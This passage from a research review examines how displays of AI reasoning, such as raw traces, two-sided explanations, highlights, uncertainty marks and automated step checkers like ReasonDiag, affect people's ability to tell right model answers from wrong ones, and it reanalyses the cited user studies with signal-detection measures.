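The problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers recruited people who had finished high school, because they wanted participants who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem alone. Each person saw one of five displays and judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random. Participants earned three dollars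 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

The displays were the answer alone, the raw trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided post-hoc explanation and a two-sided one. The summaries came from the same traces that other participants read in full, which avoids a weakness of the LSAT study.

### Discrimination with the five displays

The acceptance rates below come from the paper, and d′ and c are calculated from them. A positive c means that people leaned towards accepting answers.

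| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

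According to the abstract, only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. These figures don't support that. People told them apart about equally well with the trace and with the two-sided explanation, but they were more willing to accept answers with the trace. Neither display made the task easy, since a d′ of 0.57 corresponds to about 61% correct judgments for someone with no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers.

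Palod and colleagues give two reasons for singling out the two-sided explanation, but their results support neither. They write that it was the only display with which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but people also did both with the summary and, by a negligible margin, with the trace. They also write that no other display reduced false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but false trust was 47.3% with the answer alone and between 40.9% and 43.9% with every kind of explanation.

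People who saw the trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and practically the same share of wrong ones. The abstract also says that traces make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, which doesn't fit this result well. In terms of signal detection theory, the trace seems to have both helped people tell right answers from wrong ones and made them more willing to accept any answer. For wrong answers, these two effects work in opposite directions and would have cancelled out.

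If trace readers were as cautious as people with the two-sided explanation, with d′ at 0.57 and c at 0.19, we estimate that they would accept about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones. These rates are almost the same as in the two-sided group. A warning next to the trace might therefore work as well as a list of arguments for and against the answer, although nobody in this experiment saw one.

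The choice between the two displays would then depend on how often the model is wrong. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, the two-sided explanation prevented about one wrong acceptance for each additional right answer people rejected. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but only 5% of the answers were wrong, people with the two-sided explanation would accept about four fewer wrong answers per 1,000 than trace readers and reject about 69 more right ones. The two-sided explanation would then be better only if a missed error did at least about 20 times as much harm as a needless rejection.

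### The strength of the evidence

An appendix reports a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. The rate of correct judgments did not differ significantly between the trace and the two-sided explanation (odds ratio 1.01, p = 0.93), which agrees with the d′ values. The differences in how often people accepted wrong answers (p = 0.14) and right answers (p = 0.07) were not significant either. The appendix compares each display only with the two-sided explanation, so it doesn't test whether the trace was better than the answer alone.

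Two results favour the two-sided explanation. People made more correct judgments with it than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted fewer wrong answers than with the one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). These p-values are probably too low. The confidence interval for the odds ratio in the comparison with the answer alone is 0.53 to 0.97. An interval that narrow would normally require well over one and a half times as many judgments as Palod and colleagues collected. A direct comparison of the percentages in the same appendix gives an improvement of 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0, so there may have been no improvement.

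The d′ values are just as uncertain. If we treat all judgments as independent, the advantage over the answer alone has a p-value of about 0.11 for the trace and 0.14 for the two-sided explanation. Across all four kinds of explanation, 59.1% of judgments were correct, compared with 53.1% for the answer alone, a difference that could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). The results suggest, but don't establish, that some explanation is better than none for problems people can't solve.

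These results are too imprecise to rank the explanations. The difference in d′ between the trace and the two-sided explanation could plausibly be half a unit in either direction. The paper gives the group size as 25, but the percentages for the answer-only and two-sided groups imply 24. Researchers would need roughly 340 people for each display, with the same eight answers per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting a d′ difference of 0.2.

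### When objections help

Comparing the one-sided and two-sided explanations gives the best indication of what objections add, because the same model wrote both without seeing the trace. Adding objections reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 percentage points and of right answers by 6.3. Discrimination rose from 0.44 to 0.54, a change well within the margin of error, and c fell from 0.42 to 0.19. The objections seem to have made people more cautious, but it is unclear whether they also made people better judges. The two-sided explanations were also longer, with up to 250 words for each side, which could have contributed to the difference.

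*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human plausibility ratings for 200 answers to commonsense questions. The ratings shifted when people saw a language model's arguments for an answer, against it, or both, even though the questions were about everyday matters that people could judge for themselves. The shifts are evidence of better judgment only if ratings rose for right answers and fell for wrong ones.

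Objections help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they are more convincing when the answer is wrong. Palod and colleagues' prompt required reasons against every answer, so for a right answer, such as the one to the integral, the model could only warn of possible mistakes. If the model can't recognise a wrong answer, it will give the same kind of warning there, and readers will learn nothing from it. An objection that points to an actual mistake is much more useful, but the model can only write one if it finds the mistake.

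Researchers could test this before recruiting users by asking experts to rate how specific and convincing each objection is, without telling them which answers are wrong. If objections to right and wrong answers received similar ratings, the display could change how cautious people are but would be unlikely to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Readers who can solve the problem and readers who can't

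The results of the two experiments with full traces seem to conflict. Traces lowered scores on LSAT problems but, if anything, improved people's judgments of exam answers. One possible reason is that many people could solve the LSAT problems themselves. The answer-only group outscored the model by more than one problem on average, and a long trace may have distracted people from their own reasoning. Most people judging the exam answers had little besides the trace to base their judgments on.

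Palod and colleagues collected data relevant to this explanation. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem, and those who claimed to know the answer gave their own. The table shows the share of correct judgments.

| Participant's own assessment | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
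| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best when they saw only the model's answer or a summary, and worst with the trace and the two-sided explanation. People who could not solve the problem did best with the trace. This fits the proposed explanation, but the top row probably represents very few judgments. A rate of 79.2%, for example, could come from 19 correct judgments out of 24. Participants also chose their own categories, and some who claimed to know the answer may have been mistaken.

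The table also qualifies the paper's conclusion that two-sided explanations help most when people doubt their ability to solve a problem. People who might have solved the problem with more time were most accurate with two-sided explanations, but those who could not solve it were most accurate with the trace, by a small margin.

Readers' opinions of a display are also a poor guide to how well it helps them judge answers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's traces the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding, and found summaries and post-hoc explanations easier to follow. Yet the people who judged exam answers with R1's raw traces told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as any other group.

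## Experiments on highlighted evidence and uncertain steps

Highlights draw attention to parts of the trace without changing its wording, whereas summaries and two-sided explanations give the reader a different text. An evidence highlight links a phrase in the reasoning to the fact that supports it, so the reader can compare the two. An uncertainty highlight marks a phrase that the model may have got wrong. Colour can therefore mark supported phrases in one display and phrases that need checking in another.

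### Tagging the facts in a question

Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) developed Highlighted Chain of Thought (*HoT*), a prompt that makes a model mark its own evidence. The model first rewrites the question with numbered tags around the key facts. It then writes a step-by-step answer and puts the same tags around the phrases that refer to those facts. Software hides the tags and shows the tagged phrases in colour. For example, if a question sets a = 10 and b = c = d = 0, the model tags those values and then the line where it puts them into the formula.

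The prompt includes eight worked examples of this format. To make them, the researchers first tagged 15 examples by hand, counting a phrase as a key fact if the question could not be answered without it. GPT-4o then followed that pattern to tag eight examples for each set of problems.

Tagging also raised average accuracy across five models, by 2 to 2.6 percentage points on most types of task and by 11.4 points on puzzles and maths problems with unusual conditions. Some of this gain did not depend on accurate links. When the researchers moved the answer tags in the worked examples to random phrases, the models still scored 1.2 points higher than without tags. These gains don't show that the colours help people check the answers.

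### Faster judgments and more accepted errors

To test that, Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge ten answers each. The answers came from a pool of 120 answers to arithmetic word problems and questions about short passages, and half of the pool was wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them. This comparison isolates the effect of colour, whereas Zhou and colleagues tested coloured variables together with panels and a summary. Participants had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

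The d′ and c values below come from the average rates in the paper.

| Result | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45.2% | 27.8% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.14 | 1.39 |
| Acceptance bias, c | 0.45 | 0.11 |

Highlights made people faster and more willing to accept answers, especially wrong ones. If the spreads in the paper are standard deviations across participants and the groups were about equal in size, the difference in acceptance has a p-value of about 0.01 for wrong answers and about 0.4 for right ones. The drop in d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, could also be due to chance. The highlights mainly changed how readily people accepted answers, and there is no sign that they improved d′.

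One scoring rule may have exaggerated the harm. The researchers counted any judgment that took more than two minutes as a rejection, so running out of time on a wrong answer was scored as correct. Readers without highlights were slower and probably timed out more often. For this rule to explain the whole gap, they would have to have timed out on about 38% of their judgments of wrong answers, even if nobody with highlights timed out. That seems high given an average time of 62 seconds, but the paper doesn't report how many judgments timed out.

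In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, where half the answers in the pool were wrong, users' average accuracy was about 70% with highlights and 76% without. The paper's introduction says that highlights improve users' accuracy, but this claim relies on an estimate for more accurate models. If users kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, highlights would improve their accuracy once the model was right more than about 75% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, users would judge 81.5% of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2% without, both below the 90% they would score by accepting every answer without reading it.

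For 1,000 answers from a model that errs 10% of the time, highlights would save about four hours of reading and prevent needless rejections of about 51 of the 900 right answers. They would also let through 17 more wrong answers. Plain text would be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer did more harm than spending about 15 extra minutes reading and needlessly rejecting three right answers. Most errors in a medical or legal document would easily do more harm than that.

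### Correct highlights in wrong answers

The answers that misled participants suggest why highlights can fail. One question asked how many field goals a kicker scored in the fourth quarter of a football game. The passage mentioned three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". A reader who checked the answer against the highlights would have found that they matched. Because the same model chooses the evidence and writes the answer, a fact it overlooks is likely to be missing from both.

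A model can also highlight all the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. In a problem about a fog bank, the model highlighted the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. In another, a man has 90 yuan towards a festival that costs 420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the right facts and worked out the club's share of 84, but did not subtract it and answered 330 instead of 246. A highlight can show where a number came from, but the reader still has to check whether the model used it correctly.

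Fok and Weld's argument fits these cases, because a highlight makes one part of the check easier and people may mistake that part for the whole check. The texts were also very short, with highlighted answers to the reading questions averaging just over 100 tokens for one of the models. A trace of several thousand tokens would refer to the same facts many times, and colour might be more useful for finding them, but this experiment didn't test texts that long.

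### Sources and visible contradictions

Evidence can also come from outside the question. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links to web sources with 308 American adults. Participants answered factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, after reading a response from a fictional model. Each participant saw all eight combinations of a right or wrong response, with or without an explanation, and with or without three sources.

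| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The values of d′ are negative because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly. The wrong answer to these questions usually looked more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, while sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. When people saw an explanation alongside the sources, however, they accepted nearly as many wrong answers as when they saw the answer alone.

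People clicked on a source in only 22% to 28% of cases. If the sources helped only when people clicked on them, acceptance of wrong answers must have fallen by about 36 percentage points among those who clicked. This is plausible because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted a wrong answer. Some participants also took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. If a model cites a page that repeats its mistake, or one that readers never open, the links could do more harm than good.

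Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the model answered "yes" but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People relied less on these wrong answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that highlighting contradictions could help. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they did not highlight anything. The three contradictions also occurred naturally, in questions that may have differed from the rest in other ways.

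The results also come from short answers, not reasoning traces. ChatGPT wrote each explanation to justify an answer the researchers had supplied, so the explanations were one-sided and post hoc. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so a contradiction reliably signaled a wrong answer. In a reasoning trace, however, a model often reaches a right answer by retracting an earlier conclusion. Software that marked every contradiction would flag these successful corrections too.

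### How software estimates uncertainty

Uncertainty highlights need a signal that a phrase may be wrong, and designers can choose from several.

Token probability is the easiest measure of uncertainty to compute. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software can mark the tokens whose probability falls below a threshold. But a model can be unsure how to phrase something without being unsure whether it is true. If "so", "thus" and "therefore" each have a probability of about a third, whichever word the model picks will look doubtful. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a variable in a program. Many names would work, so each has a low probability even though none of them is a mistake.

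A false claim can also have a high probability, because the model calculates each probability given the text so far. If a trace states that half of 48 is 26 and then adds the two numbers, the model may be almost certain that the total is 74. Software that marks low-probability steps would then leave the final step unmarked, even though its result is wrong.

**Disagreement between samples** is closer to uncertainty about meaning. The model answers the same question several times, and another model checks whether each sentence in the first answer agrees with the others. This takes more computation, and because it measures consistency rather than truth, it misses any mistake that the model makes every time. On one set of arithmetic problems, HoT prompts reduced the average disagreement score from 44.6 to 36.2. But when Nguyen and colleagues had a model look for actual mistakes, it found them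 in 14.5% of answers with or without HoT.

**Stated confidence** is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. This works with any model that can answer the question, but Palod and colleagues cite research showing that models are often overconfident, particularly in specialised fields. Phrases that express certainty have a similar weakness, and Sun and colleagues found that readers trust a model more when it uses them.

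**A trained predictor** estimates how likely users are to change a piece of text, based on records of what people corrected in similar cases. This directly matches the user's task, but the predictor can't learn to mark mistakes that nobody corrects.

### Uncertainty marks in program code

Vasconcelos, who also led the maze experiments, tested two ways to choose which tokens to highlight, token probability and a trained predictor, in a study of 30 programmers. Each had up to ten minutes to repair each of three short programs that Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, had written with mistakes. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on low-probability tokens, and one had highlights from the predictor, which the paper calls an edit model. To build it, the researchers had six other programmers repair each program, then marked the tokens that at least four of them changed. Each method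 highlighted about 200 characters in total.

| Mean result | No highlights | Token probability | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (at most 10) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests that the repaired code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

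Programmers worked significantly faster with highlights from the edit model than with highlights based on token probability, but the differences in test results could be due to chance. Highlights based on token probability had no clear benefit. In a program that converted numbers to base 7, these highlights marked ordinary code such as "if" and "return", while the edit model marked only the extra zero that caused the main fault.

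The researchers also checked whether highlighting affected what programmers edited. Programmers left 53.5% of the edit model's tokens unchanged without highlighting and 35.3% with it. For low-probability tokens, the figures were 76.8% and 73.9%. Highlighting evidently prompted edits only when the tokens looked worth changing.

The edit model was a best case because it was trained on repairs to the same programs used in the test. A commercial product would have to predict mistakes in code that nobody has repaired yet. These results also come from finished code, which programmers could run and test, while readers of a trace usually have no such test.

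### Coloured numbers in search answers

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had much more success with token probability in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. In their second experiment, 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to find out which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain text. Another saw numbers in red if their token probability was 50% or lower and in green if it was higher. A third group saw only the red marks.

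All groups did well on the first two comparisons, where the tool was usually right. On the third, where the tool's first reply was often wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% with both colours and 53% with red alone. The colours helped mainly by getting people to ask again. Among those who had asked the tool for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with colours followed up on the third task, compared with 2 of 19 without.

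The colours also prompted few unnecessary follow-up questions. On the second task, where the answer was right, 5 of 24 people with colours asked one, compared with 2 of 19 without. The benefit of the colours did not show in the ratings. People with plain text rated the tool's reliability at 4.1 out of 5, and those with colours rated it at 3.8 to 4.0.

Both studies used token probabilities, but Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only measurements, while the programmers saw marks on every kind of token. A car has one correct cargo volume, so a low probability for that number is more likely to point to a possible error than to another way of phrasing the answer. A designer using token probabilities in a trace would probably do better to mark numbers, names and dates than connecting words.

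The search experiment was also unusually favourable to the colours. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so red marks usually appeared where the answer was wrong, and asking again usually produced the right answer. Models often make mistakes with high confidence and repeat them when asked again. Both experiments used models that are now obsolete, and neither tested a reasoning trace. ReasonDiag, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks*, marks steps in traces, but it relies on automated error checks as well as the model's uncertainty.

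### What an unmarked step tells the reader

Readers may assume that an unmarked step is correct, as several programmers in the code study did. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted". A missing mark should reassure readers more when the software catches more errors. Suppose it marks 60% of faulty steps and 5% of sound ones. A missing mark then reduces the odds that a step is wrong by a factor of 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. If it marks only 10% of faulty steps, a missing mark barely changes the odds.

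It is unclear whether highlights made the programmers neglect the rest of the code. With the edit model's highlights, they left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there were no highlights. These figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have marked. The rates in the paper imply that the model marked about 23% of tokens, and that without highlights the programmers would also have left about 87% of the remaining tokens unchanged. By this estimate, the highlights did not reduce attention to the rest of the code, although the mix of tasks differed slightly between conditions.

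Neglect of unmarked errors would matter most when the software marks few of the errors. Suppose readers find 60% of the errors in a plain trace and 90% of marked errors. If the software marks 60% of errors, readers need to find only 15% of the unmarked ones to match their results with the plain trace. If it marks only 30%, they need to find 47% of the unmarked ones, so even a modest loss of attention could make the display worse than plain text.

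In long traces, false marks can also far outnumber correct ones. If a trace had 200 steps and one error, software that wrongly marks 5% of sound steps would produce about ten false marks. At the 60% catch rate, only about one mark in 18 would be on the real error. Readers who check several marks and find nothing wrong have good reason to stop looking at them. One programmer said the low-probability highlights were so frequent that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

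In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who noticed an error in a reasoning chain reported much less trust in the model than those who missed it, whose trust stayed close to the level for sound reasoning. People who were suspicious from the start may have looked harder, so this doesn't prove that noticing errors lowers trust. The study did not test highlights, but readers could also keep trusting a model when an interface fails to mark an error, especially if they think the software has already checked the step.

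Missing steps were the hardest errors for people to find in that study, and they are also the hardest to highlight because there is no text to colour. In the base 7 task, removing the highlighted zero was enough to pass every test, but the program still failed in a special case that needed separate handling. Three of the nine programmers with the edit model submitted the program with this error, as did five of the 21 others. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest marking the margin where something may be missing. The software would have to recognise the gap, which it can't do from the probabilities of the words present.

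## Automated step checks and critiques shown to the reader

Most uncertainty marks come from the model that wrote the text, so they tend to miss mistakes it made with high confidence. Step verifiers check the reasoning itself for mistakes, and an interface can show the results as flags or critiques. The reader still has to decide whether each flag or critique is correct.

### How a step verifier works

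A trained step scorer, or process reward model, is a language model that has learned from labelled solutions to score every step. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a simple way to flag errors using these scores. The first step that scores below 0.5 counts as the error, and if no step does, the whole solution counts as correct.

Designers can move this threshold. For scorers without an obvious cut-off, *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested thresholds on about 40 labelled solutions from each subject and kept the best one. Raising the threshold produces more correct flags and more false ones.

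A prompted judge is a general language model, with no special training, that is given the solution and told to name the first faulty step. Some newer checkers combine the two approaches. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a short analysis of each step before its verdict. The analysis covers whether the step agrees with earlier ones, is supported by later ones, is correct in itself, and still helps answer the question.

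This scorer is given the steps after the one it is judging, while most scorers are given only the text up to that step. The later steps help with reasoning traces, where a model may try something doubtful and justify it afterward. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, adding them cut the share of cases in which the checker flagged the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

Other checkers use resources outside the language model. A retrieval checker turns a claim into web searches and compares the claim with what it finds. A formal solver is a program that uses fixed rules to check whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. The solver is very reliable, but a language model usually has to translate the sentences into formulas first. If the translation is wrong, the solver checks a different claim from the original.

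### Accuracy at finding the first wrong step

Benchmarks usually test only for the first wrong step, because it is hard to say whether a later step that relies on a wrong result is itself wrong. In ProcessBench, a widely used test, experts marked the first error in language models' solutions to maths problems, or recorded that there was none. Researchers then measure how often a checker finds the first error in a faulty solution (a) and how often it reports no error in a correct one (b). The F1 score combines these rates as 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either rate is low, so a checker that never reports an error scores 0.

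The table shows some of Zhang and colleagues' results on competition problems from the Omni-MATH set. The last column gives the average F1 over all four problem sets.

| Checker | Kind | Right step named | Sound solutions cleared | F1 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Prompted judge | 19.0% | 96.3% | 31.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Trained scorer | 29.8% | 86.1% | 44.3 | 56.5 |
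| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted reasoning model | 55.7% | 68.0% | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GenPRM-7B | Trained, writes an analysis | 68.8% | 79.7% | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Trained, writes an analysis | 72.5% | 78.3% | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 74.8% | 91.7% | 82.4 | 87.9 |

According to the abstract, the lead over strong baselines on ProcessBench is 5.4 points, but in the paper's table GPRM-14B is only 1.5 points ahead of GenPRM-7B and is 12.1 points behind o1-mini. OpenAI released o1-mini in 2024, and the ProcessBench results include no newer proprietary model, so the best current checkers are probably more accurate than any in the table.

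These solutions are also short, averaging about seven steps. Across the four problem sets, GPRM-14B raised no flags on 84% of error-free solutions. If every correct step had the same independent chance of a false alarm, that chance would be about 2.4%, and an error-free trace of 50 steps would go unflagged only about 30% of the time. The same calculation for o1-mini gives about 70%.

Checkers do worse outside mathematics. *LSR-Ben* contains 3,595 solutions from four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. In tests of 22 models, both trained scorers and prompted judges were markedly worse at finding errors in these solutions than in maths. The trained scorers tended to miss errors, while the prompted judges tended to report too many. Nearly all the available scorers had been trained only on maths, which probably explains part of the drop.

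People also found the task hard. Three trained annotators marked each solution. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their minds. Even so, all three agreed on only 76.4% of the solutions kept in the benchmark, and the researchers discarded about 15% of the original set. A reader who disagrees with a flag may therefore have a reasonable case.

*GPRM* reports that the larger model found the earliest error in 54% of AI agent traces, while GPT-4.1 found it in 28% when simply asked. In a product, either checker would put many flags in the wrong place.

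### The arithmetic of flags

Suppose a trace has 50 steps, one of which is wrong, and a checker flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones. On average, it produces 0.8 correct flags and 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 false ones, so about one flag in seven is correct. The table shows how this share changes with a better checker.

| Wrong steps caught | Sound steps cleared | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
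|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 0.8 | 4.9 | 14% |
| 100% | 90% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 17% |
| 80% | 98% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 45% |
| 80% | 99.5% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 77% |

Almost all the steps are sound, and nearly all the flags are false alarms on those steps, so catching every error barely helps. A designer who wants readers to take flags seriously has to reduce false alarms first.

The flags in the first row are almost useless for judging whether a whole trace is sound. A sound trace of 50 steps would get 5.0 flags on average and a faulty one 5.7, but both counts typically vary by about two flags either way. A reader who judged traces by counting flags would have a d′ of about 0.33, even though the checker has a d′ of 2.1 for single steps.

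The same flags could be valuable as a list of steps to read. At the pace of the plain-text readers in the study by Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, a reader would need ten minutes for 50 steps and a little over one minute for the 5.7 flagged steps. If readers recognise 90% of the errors that the checker flags, they catch 72% of all errors, more than the 60% assumed earlier for someone who reads everything. This requires that they can judge a flagged step without reading most of the trace, so the display has to show the step's premises next to it.

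Readers would also have to reject the false flags. If they wrongly accepted one in ten, about 41% of sound traces would still have at least one unfounded objection.

### ReasonDiag, from sentence to flag

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues designed ReasonDiag, described in *When the Chain Breaks*, as this kind of reading aid. They first surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models online, who read a trace containing errors and described how they looked for the errors. Some started with the plan, some started with key assumptions or results, and some looked first for repetition as a sign of trouble. Four could not follow the path from premises to conclusions through the model's corrections and changes of direction. Participants checked claims by searching the web, and one wanted a tool that would review each step and flag possible errors.

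The software works through a trace in this order:

1. It splits the text into sentences and treats each one as a step.
2. GPT-5 labels the role of each step, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, expressing uncertainty or checking earlier work.
3. GPT-5 decides whether the step makes a claim that someone could check. "Let us consider this approach" does not, and the software leaves such steps out of the checks.
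4. For each remaining step, GPT-5 reads everything before it and lists the earlier steps it directly relies on. The result is a premise tree.
5. A tool called Loki breaks the factual claims into web searches and sorts the results into those that support the claim, refute it or are irrelevant.
6. GPT-5 translates each conclusion and its premises into logical formulas, and then into a program for Z3, a formal solver, which checks the step.

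The last two checks complement each other, as the paper's example shows. In it, a trace gives 1992 as the Hubble telescope's launch year and subtracts that from 2025 to find how many years have passed. A logic check should pass the subtraction because it follows from the premise, but only the web search can reveal that the telescope was actually launched in 1990.

If the sources conflict, or the search finds none, ReasonDiag flags the claim as a factual error. Chen and colleagues chose this rule to catch as many errors as possible, leaving users to dismiss the false alarms. A true but obscure claim therefore gets the same label as a false one. The researchers also intend the logic check to flag even small leaps and unstated assumptions, both of which are common in ordinary reasoning.

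Chen and colleagues' account of the solver is also puzzling. They describe giving it the premises and the conclusion, and counting the result "unsatisfiable", which means these cannot all be true, as a sign of error. Taken literally, this would catch a conclusion that contradicts its premises but miss one that merely doesn't follow from them. The standard test gives the solver the premises and the negation of the conclusion, and the conclusion follows if that combination is unsatisfiable.

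The interface shows the results in two diagrams beside the original text. In the arc diagram, the steps are circles along a horizontal line, with faulty ones in red. Red arcs above the line run forward from a faulty step to the steps that depend on it. Grey arcs below it run back from expressions of uncertainty to the steps they concern. Users can filter the steps by type, or by how much other steps or the final answer depend on them.

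The second diagram groups the steps under short summaries and joins premises to conclusions with lines. A green circle with a red outline marks a step that is sound in itself but relies on a faulty one. Clicking a flagged step shows the evidence for and against the claim or, if the error is logical, the full list of premises.

### The accuracy of its flags

Chen and colleagues tested the checks on 13 long traces from an existing benchmark. Annotators labelled the 1,171 sentences that contained a checkable claim. The researchers compared ReasonDiag with asking GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong. The figures are averages over the 13 traces.

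| Method | Share of flags that were right (precision) | Share of errors flagged (recall) | F1 of precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 30.6% | 80.1% | 0.386 |
| GPT-5, one yes-or-no question per sentence | 43.2% | 65.8% | 0.470 |

ReasonDiag flagged more errors than the single question did, but about seven in ten of its flags were wrong. The gain in recall is also uncertain, since ReasonDiag found a larger share of the errors in 7 of the 13 traces, a smaller share in 3 and the same share in 3. A paired comparison of the figures in the appendix gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the gain in recall and about 0.02 for the loss of precision. A designer could reasonably start with the single question, which requires much less computation.

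Many of the false alarms had the same cause. In one trace, the model correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The web search found a related but not equivalent claim, Loki counted it as a refutation, and ReasonDiag flagged a run of 18 steps. In that trace, 8% of the flags were correct.

Such inherited errors made up 44.5% of all false alarms. They take less work to dismiss than independent ones, because a reader who follows the arcs back to the first flag and dismisses it can dismiss the others too. Removing all the inherited errors would raise precision from 31% to roughly 44%, about the same as for the single question.

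All 13 traces contained errors, so the test doesn't show how many steps ReasonDiag would flag in a trace without errors. The annotators also counted mistakes that the model later corrected, so ReasonDiag can correctly flag a step whose error doesn't affect the answer. The reader then needs the arcs to see that the error didn't carry into later steps.

### Interviews with 16 users

Sixteen people from one university used ReasonDiag to examine reasoning traces for a calculation and a question about baseball statistics. The traces contained errors, and participants had to judge whether the reasoning was right, find the faulty step and explain the cause. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the tool 6.25 for locating errors and 6.00 for judging correctness. The lowest rating among the design and workflow questions, 5.44, was for how clearly the overview showed the spread of errors. One participant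 said that once many lines crossed, nobody could tell which steps they connected.

Two cases show how the diagrams can help. A mathematics student started at the final answer, which had a red outline, and followed the red path back through a 97-step trace to where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it. A machine-learning student noticed that the model had first given a baseball statistic with "I'm not sure" and later treated it as established without finding new evidence. Those two passages may be pages apart in a long text.

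The paper concludes that ReasonDiag works better than reading plain text alone, but nobody in the interviews used plain text for comparison. It reports participants' ratings and comments, but not how many of them found the right step. The ratings also don't show whether participants could recognise false flags, which made up most of the flags they saw. Several participants asked for the software to distinguish missing evidence from contradicting evidence. This would be easy to add because the software already has the information, and it would stop the display from labelling unconfirmed claims as errors.

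### People, checkers and the two together

A critique gives readers a specific objection to consider, which should be easier to assess than a red mark. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2022 with critiques of summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that evaluators who saw model-written critiques identified about 50% more flaws than they did without help, but it describes the tasks as relatively simple. The figure also doesn't measure how often people accepted mistaken objections.

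In 2024, McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of program code with CriticGPT, a model trained at OpenAI. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. There was also a trade-off between catching more problems and inventing fewer. If a critic is better than its readers, showing them its critiques can raise their accuracy even when they add nothing of their own. To find out whether readers contribute, experimenters have to measure the readers alone, the critic alone and both together.

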